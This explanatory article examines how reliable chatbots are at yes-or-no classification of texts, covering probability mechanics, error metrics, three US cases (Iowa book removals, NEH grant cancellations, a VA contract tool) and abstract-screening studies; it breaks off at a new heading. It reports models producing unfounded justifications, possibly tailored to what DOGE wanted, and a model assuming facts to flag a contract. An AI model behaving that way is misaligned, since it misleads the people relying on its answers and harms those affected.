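# How reliable are chatbots at answering yes-or-no questions about a text?

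## What is being asked when a chatbot must answer yes or no about a text?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People mostly use chatbots to write and look things up, but they also use them to sort documents. An office with thousands of documents may ask the same yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether a patient record meets the criterion for a trial, and act on the replies. *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books* (Hagy, 2023) describes a school district in Mason City, Iowa, that asked ChatGPT whether library books contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". The reply to such a question is one word, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. Its reliability depends on how the chatbot produces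 the answer, how much of the text it received, and whether the question has a right answer.

### How the word comes out

"Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?" comes from bAbI, a set of reading exercises for machines that Bhatt and Ivanova used in *RBCorr* (2026) to test twelve language models. The text, the question and any instructions together form the prompt, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. When the prompt asks for yes or no, most of the probability usually goes to "Yes" and "No", with some left over for openings like "It" or "Based". The program picks one token, which decides a one-word answer, then adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next token.

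Researchers who want to measure a model often skip the pick and look at the probabilities themselves. Bhatt and Ivanova took whichever of the two words had the higher log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) as the model's answer. They had to pool two versions of each word, because "Yes" with a space before it and "Yes" without one are different tokens. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reduces the matter to a single number. If y is the score of the token that stands for yes and n the score of the token that stands for no, then

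P(yes) = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

The formula ignores every token except "Yes" and "No". If a model puts 40% of its probability on "Yes", 20% on "No" and 40% on hedging, the formula gives 67% for yes.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the program's choice of each token. The software divides every score by the temperature before it works out the probabilities, so a low value widens the gaps between candidates and a high value narrows them. A glossary in Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, training material from a database company, gives an example in which the leading word has a probability of 66.5% at temperature 1, 86.7% at 0.5 and 50.6% at 2. The order of the candidates never changes. In an invented example, a model gives "Yes" 55% and "No" 45% at temperature 1. The split becomes 60 to 40 at 0.5 and 88 to 12 at 0.1. At zero the program always takes the likeliest token, so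 the user sees "Yes" every time. A question on which the model splits 99 to 1 produces the same "Yes", so the one-word answer leaves out useful information about how strongly the model favoured it.

Developers can sometimes recover the probabilities behind a model's answer. Some APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends prompts to a model, return log-probabilities on request. OpenAI (2023) suggested using them to set confidence thresholds in classification tasks. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows code that subtracts the second-best answer's log-probability from the best one's and flags the case as ambiguous, for possible human review, when the gap is below a chosen margin. People using a chat window generally have no such controls. The University of Virginia's guide to the models it hosts, for example, lists temperature as a setting for API access only.

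OpenAI's strongest models no longer provide log-probabilities through the API either. These are reasoning models, which generate hidden text before the visible reply, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request that has reasoning switched on. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, though they still can in smaller models such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. So a hospital or grant office that pays for the best available model gets a better-considered answer but no direct measure of how close the decision was.

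Reasoning also changes what the answer is based on. With reasoning off, a chatbot told to say "Yes" or "No" and then explain generates the answer first, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce it. With reasoning on, the chatbot generates hidden text before the answer, and the answer depends on that text.

A chatbot's "Yes" can also reflect things other than its verdict on the proposition. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates that verdict from a preference for the word itself and from the effect of which option the prompt prints first. A single answer mixes all three. Bhatt and Ivanova found that the preference for a word can be large. Their question sets had equal numbers of right answers of each kind, yet on the yes-no sets the models leaned moderately towards "No". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model not yet trained to follow instructions,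 gave the same answer to about 91% of the bAbI questions and got 59% right. The researchers then took 100 questions with known answers, calculated the model's average log-probability for each word, and subtracted those averages from its log-probabilities on the remaining questions. Accuracy rose to about 88%, which shows that the original scores contained information about Julie's whereabouts that a general preference for one word had obscured.

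The 59% comes from a small model without instruction training, so it should not be taken as a figure for a commercial chatbot. The instruction-trained version of the same model began at 86.6% and gained only about two points from the correction, and larger models were also less biased towards one answer. Still, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme bias towards one answer in current instruction-trained and reasoning models on logic questions about probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers* guards against this bias by having the model reply with A or B and choosing at random, for each question, which letter means true, but few people typing a question into a chat window will do this.

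### How much of the text the model has

Julie's story is five words long, so it fits in any prompt. A user asking about a novel can paste in the whole book or part of it, or just give its title, and the yes-or-no reply looks the same in each case.

It is now practical to give a chatbot a whole book. The book has to fit in the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for that model. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, at the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words. The prompt then contains everything needed for a correct answer, so any error comes from how the model read the text.

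A user who supplies only a chapter, a blurb or an abstract is asking a narrower question than the one they typed, because "no" can only mean that nothing in the supplied text points to yes. A 300-word summary of a novel will rarely mention a scene on page 212, so when the question is whether something occurs anywhere in a text, chatbots given a summary tend to miss things that do occur. The model can also receive only part of a text without the user knowing. Some chat products search a long upload for passages that resemble the question and pass only those to the model, while the user may well believe it processed the whole file.

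When a prompt gives only a book's title, the chatbot gives a closed-book answer, one that draws only on what the model retained from training. The Mason City question was of this kind, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a prompt with a slot for the name of the book. The model calculates the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" just as before, but they now depend on what the training data contained about that title, which could be the full text, reviews and plot summaries, or a list of books that parents have complained about. There may be plenty about a famous novel and almost nothing about an obscure one, and there is nothing at all about a book that appeared after the model's training data ends (April 30, 2026, for GPT-6 Astra). A well-behaved chatbot might admit that it has too little information, but a prompt that permits only yes or no leaves no room for that. Web search can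 help if the chatbot has it, though it will more often find a summary or a review than the book itself.

### Whether the question has an answer

Scoring a chatbot requires a reference answer, which is the answer the scorer treats as correct. It usually comes from careful human readers. Nobody will argue about the reference answer to "Is Julie in the bedroom?" The question "Does this book contain a sex act?" is a little harder, since readers could disagree about a scene that cuts away at the bedroom door. But a reader can still prove a "yes" by pointing to a page, or establish a "no" by reading the whole book without finding a sex act.

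Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the US government, asked ChatGPT about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. According to the legal site SDNY Blog's account of the court's ruling, they gave it descriptions of the grants. The prompt that Fortune (2026) printed began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It did not define DEI, which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and only the words "at all" indicated how strong the relation had to be. If a grant were for a history of a Black church congregation, one reader might say yes because the subject is a racial minority, while another might say no because the project is ordinary local history with no diversity programme. Both readers would understand the description but disagree about what counts as DEI.

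An error rate for such a question means little until someone defines what counts as a yes. A prompt without a definition leaves the choice to the model, which may apply different definitions to different grants. The prompt can avoid this by stating what counts, preferably as something a reader could find in the text, such as "Does the description state that the project selects its participants by race?" People can still object that this is the wrong test, but they can check whether the chatbot applied it correctly.

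### Counting the errors

A chatbot's answer can differ from the reference answer in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" where the reference answer is no, and a false negative is the reverse. An accuracy score counts both kinds of error together, which matters a great deal when one of the two answers is rare.

In an invented example, an office asks a chatbot the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 texts, and the true answer is yes for 50 of them. The base rate, the share of all texts for which the true answer is yes, is 5%. The chatbot answers "yes" for 96% of those 50 texts, which is its sensitivity, and "no" for 90% of the other 950, which is its specificity.

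| | True answer yes | True answer no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says yes | 48 | 95 | 143 |
| Chatbot says no | 2 | 855 | 857 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The chatbot is right on 48 + 855 = 903 texts, so its accuracy is about 90%. It misses only two of the cases the office was looking for, but 95 of the 143 texts it flags are false alarms. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, is therefore 48/143, or about 34%.

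People find this hard to believe the first time, because they hear "catches 96% of the real cases" as "is right 96% of the time when it flags something". Statisticians call the mistake confusion of the inverse. The arithmetic behind it is simply that 10% of a large group outnumbers 96% of a small one. If s is sensitivity, c specificity and b the base rate,

precision = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

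The same chatbot's precision would be about 91% at a base rate of 50% and about 9% at a base rate of 1%. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate of 5%, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.4%. A vendor's precision figure from a test set that is half yes and half no is therefore a poor guide to precision on an archive where yes is rare.

Whether 34% is bad depends on what the office does with a flag. If a person then reads all 143 flagged texts, the office avoids reading the other 857 but misses two that should have been flagged, which many offices would accept. If the office cancels a grant whenever the chatbot flags a text, 95 of the 143 cancellations are mistakes.

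Accuracy would not have revealed any of this, and it can favour a useless program. A program that answers "no" to every text without reading it scores 95% on the same 1,000 texts and beats the chatbot, though its sensitivity is zero. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* guards against this by computing accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, and reporting the lower of the two. The small Llama model scored 59% on bAbI. If it leaned towards "No" there, as it did on the yes-no sets generally, it got nearly every true "no" right but only about 18% of the true "yes" cases, and the lower figure describes it much better than the average does.

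Another common correction is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It asks how much better two sets of answers agree than they would if each side had kept its overall share of yes and no but dealt the answers out at random. With p as the observed agreement and q as the agreement to expect from chance,

kappa = (p − q) / (1 − q)

In the invented example, p is 0.903. The chatbot says yes to 14.3% of texts and the reference answers are yes for 5%, so chance gives q = 0.143 × 0.05 + 0.857 × 0.95, or about 0.82. Kappa is then about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that always says "no" gets exactly 0. Kappa can't replace the table, because it also depends on the base rate. The same chatbot would score 0.86 if half of the texts were true yes cases.

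Researchers also use kappa to compare two human readers, which is a reasonable first check on whether a question has usable reference answers. Kappa can also compare a chatbot with itself, but the result is easy to misread because a chatbot can repeat its mistakes. Suppose an office runs its 1,000 texts twice and gets identical answers, which doesn't always happen even with identical queries. The kappa between the runs is 1. If both runs wrongly flagged the same 95 texts and missed the same two, each run has a kappa of only 0.46 against the reference answers.

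## What happened when institutions acted on the answers?

In 2023 and 2025, three public bodies in the United States asked language models yes-or-no questions about documents and used the answers to help decide which books to pull or which funding to cancel. Reporters reconstructed two of the cases, and a lawsuit produced the records of the third. The three bodies gave the models very different amounts of text. A school district in Iowa gave ChatGPT only the titles of books. Officials reviewing humanities grants gave it a short summary of each grant, and a programmer at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave a model the first few pages of each contract.

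### Library books in Mason City, Iowa

Iowa enacted Senate File 496 in May 2023. The law required school library books to be "age appropriate" and free of "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", and districts had about three months to comply. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in Mason City, said it was "simply not feasible to read every book". She described her district's alternative in Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023). Administrators listed commonly challenged books, then dropped from the list those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title that the district's libraries held, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". They supplied no text from the books. If ChatGPT answered yes, the district moved the book from the shelves to storage.

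Nineteen books were removed this way. They included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and H.G. Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*, an account of a Texas high school football team.

Reporters who asked ChatGPT about the same books got different answers, though neither attempt used exactly the district's question. Popular Science asked in one prompt which of the 19 titles had "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT put four in that category, six under mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and nine under little or no explicit content. The drop from 19 to four may be largely due to the word "explicit", which the Iowa law does not use, or to asking about all the titles at once. *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports a closer attempt, which asked about *Friday Night Lights* alone but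 used the wording "depict or describe a sexual act". ChatGPT replied "No", while the district's screenshots showed a "yes".

Popular Science also asked ChatGPT twice about Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*. The first reply was that the novel has "little to no explicit sexual content", and the second was that it describes a sexual assault. Both could be true, since a novel can describe an assault without explicit detail. But an administrator applying the Iowa law would have kept the book after the first reply and removed it after the second.

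Exman defended the use of ChatGPT by citing time and legal risk more than accuracy. She told Popular Science that the district wanted "a defensible process" and a good-faith effort to comply "with minimal time and energy". She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she didn't want to remove any books and was trying to protect teachers, whom the law made personally liable. Her defence has some merit, because the district started with books that had already been challenged over sex, and a nervous administrator could have removed them all without asking anyone. Each "no" from ChatGPT kept one of those books on the shelf. But a "no" gave teachers weak protection, because ChatGPT had answered without being given the book's text.

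The district made two early checks. Exman, who had taught English, compared the answers with her own knowledge of some of the books, and a teacher librarian looked over the final list and found nothing surprising. The librarian's reaction shows that the answers were plausible, as one would expect from a model trained on a great deal of writing about famous and often-challenged novels. But a librarian who knows a book mainly by its reputation may make the same mistake as the model.

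Bissinger publicly objected that his book "depicts no sexual acts whatsoever", and staff themselves then looked for the passages. Exman gave the result in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse 'Friday Night Lights' ban after backlash*. For 13 of the 19 titles, staff relied on sources such as Book Looks and Common Sense Media, websites that describe books' contents for parents. For the other six, they used detailed summaries to find the sections worth reading, or read the whole book. Three titles went back on the shelves: *Friday Night Lights*, *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* and *Killing Mr. Griffin*.

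By the district's own reading, ChatGPT was right about 16 of the 19 books it flagged, a precision of 84%. This figure is rough, because one more reversal would have lowered it to 79% and the reference answers for most of the titles came at least partly from other websites. Exman's wording suggests that those sites supplied an offending passage for all 13 books. If so, ChatGPT's three errors were all among the six books that staff had to check themselves. Those six were already more likely to be mistakes, because no website had listed a passage from them.

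The 84% is also due in large part to a high base rate, since books challenged over sexual content are much more likely than other books to contain a sex act. In an invented example where 60% of the titles on such a list contain one, a chatbot with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75% would have a precision of 84%. If a school ran the same chatbot over its entire library, where perhaps 5% of books contain a sex act, precision would fall to 16%.

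Exman's account of the check covers only the flagged titles. Unless someone reads the books that got a "no", we can't know what share of the books containing a sex act ChatGPT found. If four of the "no" books contained one, ChatGPT found 16 out of 20, or 80%, but if 16 of them did, it found half.

### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds historians, archives, museums and documentary makers. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable (N/A). On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, of DOGE, met the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and they received the ratings the next day.

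Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated N/A. There were 1,162 of them, according to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by the scholarly groups and writers who sued over what followed. He pasted each grant's description into ChatGPT below a standard prompt that asked whether the grant related "at all" to DEI. It called for a factual reply of under 120 characters, consisting of "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation.

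ChatGPT received only the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet. Judge Colleen McMahon called these descriptions "cursory" in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, though Cavanaugh testified that he found them thorough. He also testified that he and Fox did not look at the applications, the project websites or anything else.

Fox never gave ChatGPT his own definition of DEI. According to the plaintiffs, he considered a grant DEI if it was about any particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. The table shows that definition alongside five entries from the plaintiffs' filing, McMahon's opinion and the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026), a spreadsheet in the court record.

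| What the grant was for | Reason recorded for the "yes" | Does it meet Fox's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | It explores their engagement with the Holocaust | Yes |
| A biography of Oscar Adams Jr. | It covers the life of a Black lawyer and jurist | Yes |
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics | No |
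| A way to digitise anatomical flap books so that the flaps still work | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" | No |
| Care of about 1,500 museum objects after a flood in Roswell | It supports a collections intern | No |

NEH staff had rated the Holocaust anthology N/A, while Fox would have counted it, so whether it is a false positive depends on whose definition is used as the reference. McMahon thought the wording "at all" explained why general references to history, culture or identity so often produced a "yes". She was probably right about many of the entries, but the wording can't explain the result for the plastics grant, which has nothing to do with DEI on any ordinary definition. ChatGPT's explanation for that grant simply summarised the project and added "#DEI" at the end. It was also nearly 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit.

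McMahon offered another explanation, as a likely guess: ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests what DOGE hoped to find and supplied reasons to match. This would require the model to have access to the earlier requests when it answered the later ones, which it does within a single conversation but not across separate queries.

ChatGPT may have said yes to about two in three of the grants it was asked about. The spreadsheet of its answers runs from row 2 to row 1163, which makes 1,162 grants. The plaintiffs mention roughly 400 grants that neither ChatGPT nor NEH's own staff had flagged. If all of these were in the spreadsheet, ChatGPT said yes to about 760. This is only an estimate, because the lists changed as they went back and forth between DOGE and the agency. Fortune reported that DOGE had analysed 1,163 grants with ChatGPT and flagged 1,057, which would be 91%. However,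 the plaintiffs explain that the 1,057 includes grants that NEH staff had rated low, medium or high and that Fox had not put to ChatGPT. The 1,163 appears to be the number of the spreadsheet's last row.

Fox testified that a person had reviewed every answer. In the deposition transcript posted by the American Historical Association (2026), he said he had read every grant description and that the model only pulled out key words and phrases, so that McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson could see why a grant might be DEI. He also said, "We made edits on every single one." When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked why he had needed a model if he had already read the grants, he said he could have filled in the column himself and didn't know why he hadn't.

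The plaintiffs say that the final spreadsheet reproduced ChatGPT's explanations word for word, except where it recorded that NEH staff had flagged the entry. Their evidence is stronger because they cite the two spreadsheets, which anyone can compare. If Fox did edit every entry, he left in an explanation that ties a museum's flood repairs to DEI through an intern.

McDonald and Wolfson reviewed the list next, without knowing that a chatbot had helped write it. Fox told them in an email of 19 March, *Exhibit 13* (2026) in the court record, that staff had rated all the attached grants N/A and that "we flagged for DEI involvement upon review". A reader would assume that two people had studied the grants and disagreed with the staff.

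The terms of the review also favoured cancellation. In an email of 31 March, *Exhibit 17* (2026), McDonald reported that he and Wolfson had gone through the N/A list that day. On Fox's instructions they had removed only the grants that seemed not to conflict with the administration's priorities, so any grant left on the list would be cancelled. They could not save a grant just by finding that ChatGPT had flagged it for a poor reason.

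McDonald objected anyway. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the N/A projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and that grants should continue wherever the stated rationale showed no DEI component. He conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald individual entries, he said that the one about flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

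Fox sent most of the termination notices on 2 April, under McDonald's name. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. According to the plaintiffs, DOGE presumed that the 400 or so unflagged grants were wasteful and marked them for termination unless they aligned with the administration. Wolfson texted McDonald afterwards that DOGE had "cut grants having nothing to do with DEI". DOGE would therefore probably have cancelled most of the grants even if ChatGPT had answered every question correctly. The answers mattered mainly because they gave DOGE a written reason to cancel grants that the agency's own staff had cleared.

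McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in May 2026. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). A more accurate chatbot would not have helped the government, because sorting the grants exactly as Fox wished would still have meant sorting them by viewpoint, and DOGE would still have had no authority to cancel them.

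McMahon permanently barred the terminations and told the government to rescind its letters. Her order did not require the government to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

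The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, joined the VA on 17 March. The next day, with an AI system's help, he wrote a tool to review its contracts. He had no background in health care or government. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and the list of contracts it flagged, showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement, and interviewed him.

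The tool ran each contract through a model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The prompt included instructions to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag "soft services", anything to do with DEI, and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. It did not define DEI or core medical services.

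This question is much harder than the one in Mason City. Nobody can tell from a contract alone whether VA employees could do the work, because that depends on who works at the VA and what else they have to do. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages that mostly contain summary information. According to ProPublica, OpenAI had models at the time that could take in more than 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

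The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model sometimes picked up an irrelevant number from the page and sometimes had an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in public databases, and sorting the contracts by value would have revealed the repeated $34 million figure.

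Some of the yes-or-no decisions were no better. The model flagged several contracts for internet service in VA offices, on the grounds that an internet connection is several steps removed from patient care. For another contract, it marked every field "not found" but still called the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". That contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. Lavingia's prompt offered no "cannot tell" option, and the model treated a lack of evidence about patient care as a reason to cancel.

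The tool also seems to have become more likely to flag contracts over time. Lavingia told ProPublica that one part of the prompt probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the prompt's only clarifications about past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Such changes raise sensitivity but usually also produce more false positives.

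Lavingia and the VA both said that people made the final decisions. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below. He said that no contract ended "without human review" and that staff later corrected the invented values. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, did several rounds of review. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent", but Lavingia said he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

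ProPublica found less evidence about the review than about the tool. VA employees told its reporters that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. But those experiences date from early 2025, before Lavingia arrived, so they show how the VA handled earlier lists, not his. They are still a reason not to assume that the "multiple reviews" were careful.

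ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on Lavingia's list that the VA had since cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid for blood-sample analysis for a VA research project. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall but did not give Congress the details. Two dozen is about 1% of the list. The reviewers may have rejected nearly everything the tool flagged, or the VA may have cancelled many more contracts that ProPublica could not trace. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the VA would have cancelled those two dozen without the tool.

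### Why the cases give no error rate

Measuring how often a chatbot is wrong requires knowing how many of its "yes" answers and how many of its "no" answers were right. Mason City roughly checked its 19 "yes" titles. ProPublica's examples of bad decisions all come from contracts that the VA's tool flagged, because those were the ones its source provided. There is no published count of what the model missed in either case.

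The NEH grants look more promising as a test, because the agency's staff had rated all 1,162 of them before Fox put them to ChatGPT. But by the plaintiffs' account, the staff had judged whether a grant *promoted* DEI, while Fox asked whether it *related at all* to DEI. A biography of a Black judge could reasonably get a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second. If the staff ratings are the reference answers, the correct answer was "no" every time, and on the rough count above ChatGPT gave it for about a third of the grants, which would be a very low specificity. The disagreement reflects both ChatGPT's mistakes and the change of question, and only someone who reread the descriptions using one definition could separate them.

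We know about these three cases because an author backed by a newspaper protested about his book, grant holders sued, and somebody gave ProPublica the VA's code. Nobody would have had a reason to do any of this if the chatbots had answered well. Wrong "no" answers are even less likely to surface, because few people complain when a school keeps a book or a department goes on paying for a contract. Nearly all the mistakes on record in these cases are therefore false positives, but that doesn't mean that chatbots lean towards "yes", and the models in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests leaned towards "no".

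## How often are the answers right when the model has the text?

None of the three public bodies measured how often its model was wrong. Researchers have measured this for similar questions by comparing a model's answers with those people had already given about the same texts. Most of this work is in medicine, where people already answer the same yes-or-no questions about thousands of documents. Less of it covers contracts or the labels that social scientists attach to texts.

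### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to gather every study on one question, such as whether blue-light filtering glasses help people sleep. Reviewers start with a broad database search that may return thousands of records. They screen each record by its title and abstract, then read the full text of studies that might meet the review's criteria. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite an earlier measurement of screening time, 89 seconds per record. Wrongly rejecting a study is much worse than wrongly passing one, because nobody rechecks the rejected studies, while the full-text reading will catch any that should not have passed.

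In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) repeated the searches for the 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews with strict methods, and got 119,695 records with abstracts. The reference answer was yes if the original review had included the study, which was true of only 271 records (a base rate of 0.23%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, found about 223 of the 271 studies (a sensitivity of 82%). It also flagged more than 2,000 other records (a specificity of 98%), so just under 10% of the records it flagged were correct (its precision).

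On a smaller set of 800 records, the same model had a precision of 92.5%. Its sensitivity was also 82%, and its specificity was slightly lower, at 97%. The smaller set contained all 271 eligible studies but only 529 others, so the right answer was yes for a third of the records. In a real search, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, but a reader who saw only this result would expect about one in 13.

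A precision of 10% is less bad than it sounds. The Cochrane authors' own decisions at this stage had a precision of only 23.5%, because an abstract often leaves out what a reviewer needs to know.

Sanghera and colleagues also had three researchers screen the 800 records by hand. The researchers each found between 72% and 78% of the eligible studies, with specificities of about 96%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than all three on both measures. GPT-4o found 91% of the eligible studies but had a specificity of 90%. GPT-3.5, with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, missed no eligible studies but wrongly passed 61% of the ineligible records. The models had to answer in at most five tokens, so none could write out its reasoning first. The human scores may be somewhat low, since Sanghera and colleagues cite earlier research in which one trained person found 87% of eligible studies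 and two people screening every abstract found 97%.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports the best published result, which is for otto-SR, a workflow built on models such as GPT-4.1, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level researchers, who worked in pairs according to a 2026 conference abstract by project leader Cao, scored 81.7% and 98.1%. Neither account gives the share of records that belonged in the reviews. If it was 5%, about 71% of the records otto-SR selected would be correct, and if it was 1%, about 32% would be. The developers ran the test themselves, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because the tool was still unreleased in 2026, according to UBC Wiki.

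In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) found that GPT-5 screened abstracts well for one review and badly for another. The first review looked at social conditions in studies that track mental health through digital devices. GPT-5 found 57 of the 63 studies that the reviewers finally included and wrongly flagged 82 others. The second review asked how many patients have early symptoms before psychosis begins. GPT-5 found only 37 of its 71 included studies, missing nearly half, and wrongly flagged 188 others. GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, found 57 of the 71 but wrongly flagged 642 others.

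Rewording the criteria can move a model along this trade-off. For the second review, Godhwani and Benrimoh rewrote the criteria to be more structured and to favour inclusion. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, then found 60 of the 71 studies, up from 31, but its false positives rose from 159 to 1,896, about a quarter of all records.

People and models did about equally well on a conceptually difficult review. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared them at screening 1,131 records for research that treats human gaze as socially meaningful. This is hard to judge because not all eye-tracking studies treat gaze that way, and some studies that do describe it in other terms. The lead reviewer, a team of four trained students and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies known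 to be eligible and sent 42% to 45% of all records to full-text reading. Gemini 3.1 found 84% of the eligible studies but sent 57% of all records to full-text reading.

Newer models have brought little improvement on at least one large benchmark. In October 2026 Huotala and colleagues compared eight new models with seven older ones on reviews in software engineering, using a set of 34,528 records and a 5% sample of it. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers. With TP and TN as the true positives and negatives, and FP and FN as the false ones,

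MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect set of answers scores 1 and random answers score about 0. The average across reviews rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. The chatbot in the earlier 1,000-text example, with its many false alarms, would score 0.54. Scores varied more between reviews than between models.

| Test and model | Records | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
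|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 119,695 | 0.23% | 82% | 98% | 10% |
| Sanghera and colleagues, GPT-4o | 119,695 | 0.23% | 90% | 95% | 4% |
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR | 32,357 | not given | 97% | 98% | not given |
| Godhwani and Benrimoh, GPT-5, first review | 821 | 7.7% | 90% | 89% | 41% |
| Godhwani and Benrimoh, GPT-5, second review | 7,741 | 0.9% | 52% | 98% | 16% |
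| Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 1,131 | 28% | 82–83% | about 72% | about 53% |

The last two figures for GPT-5.4 are rough, because they treat every record without confirmed eligibility as a "no".

These results are broadly in line with older ones. Kim, Rickard and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models for title/abstract screening*, pooled studies from before mid-2024 and found a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 89%. The plausible range for sensitivity was wide, from 62% to 92%. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, from 2026, also reports good results, with sensitivities of 82% to 93% and specificities of 95% to 99% on two questions about liver disease.

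False positives outnumber false negatives in most of these tests because most records are ineligible, but the error rate is often higher among the eligible records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly passed 2% of the ineligible records and missed 18% of the eligible ones. Reviewers can tolerate a 2% false positive rate, since the model still removes most of the reading. Losing nearly one relevant study in five is harder to accept, although some human screeners lose as many.

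### Checking patient records against trial criteria

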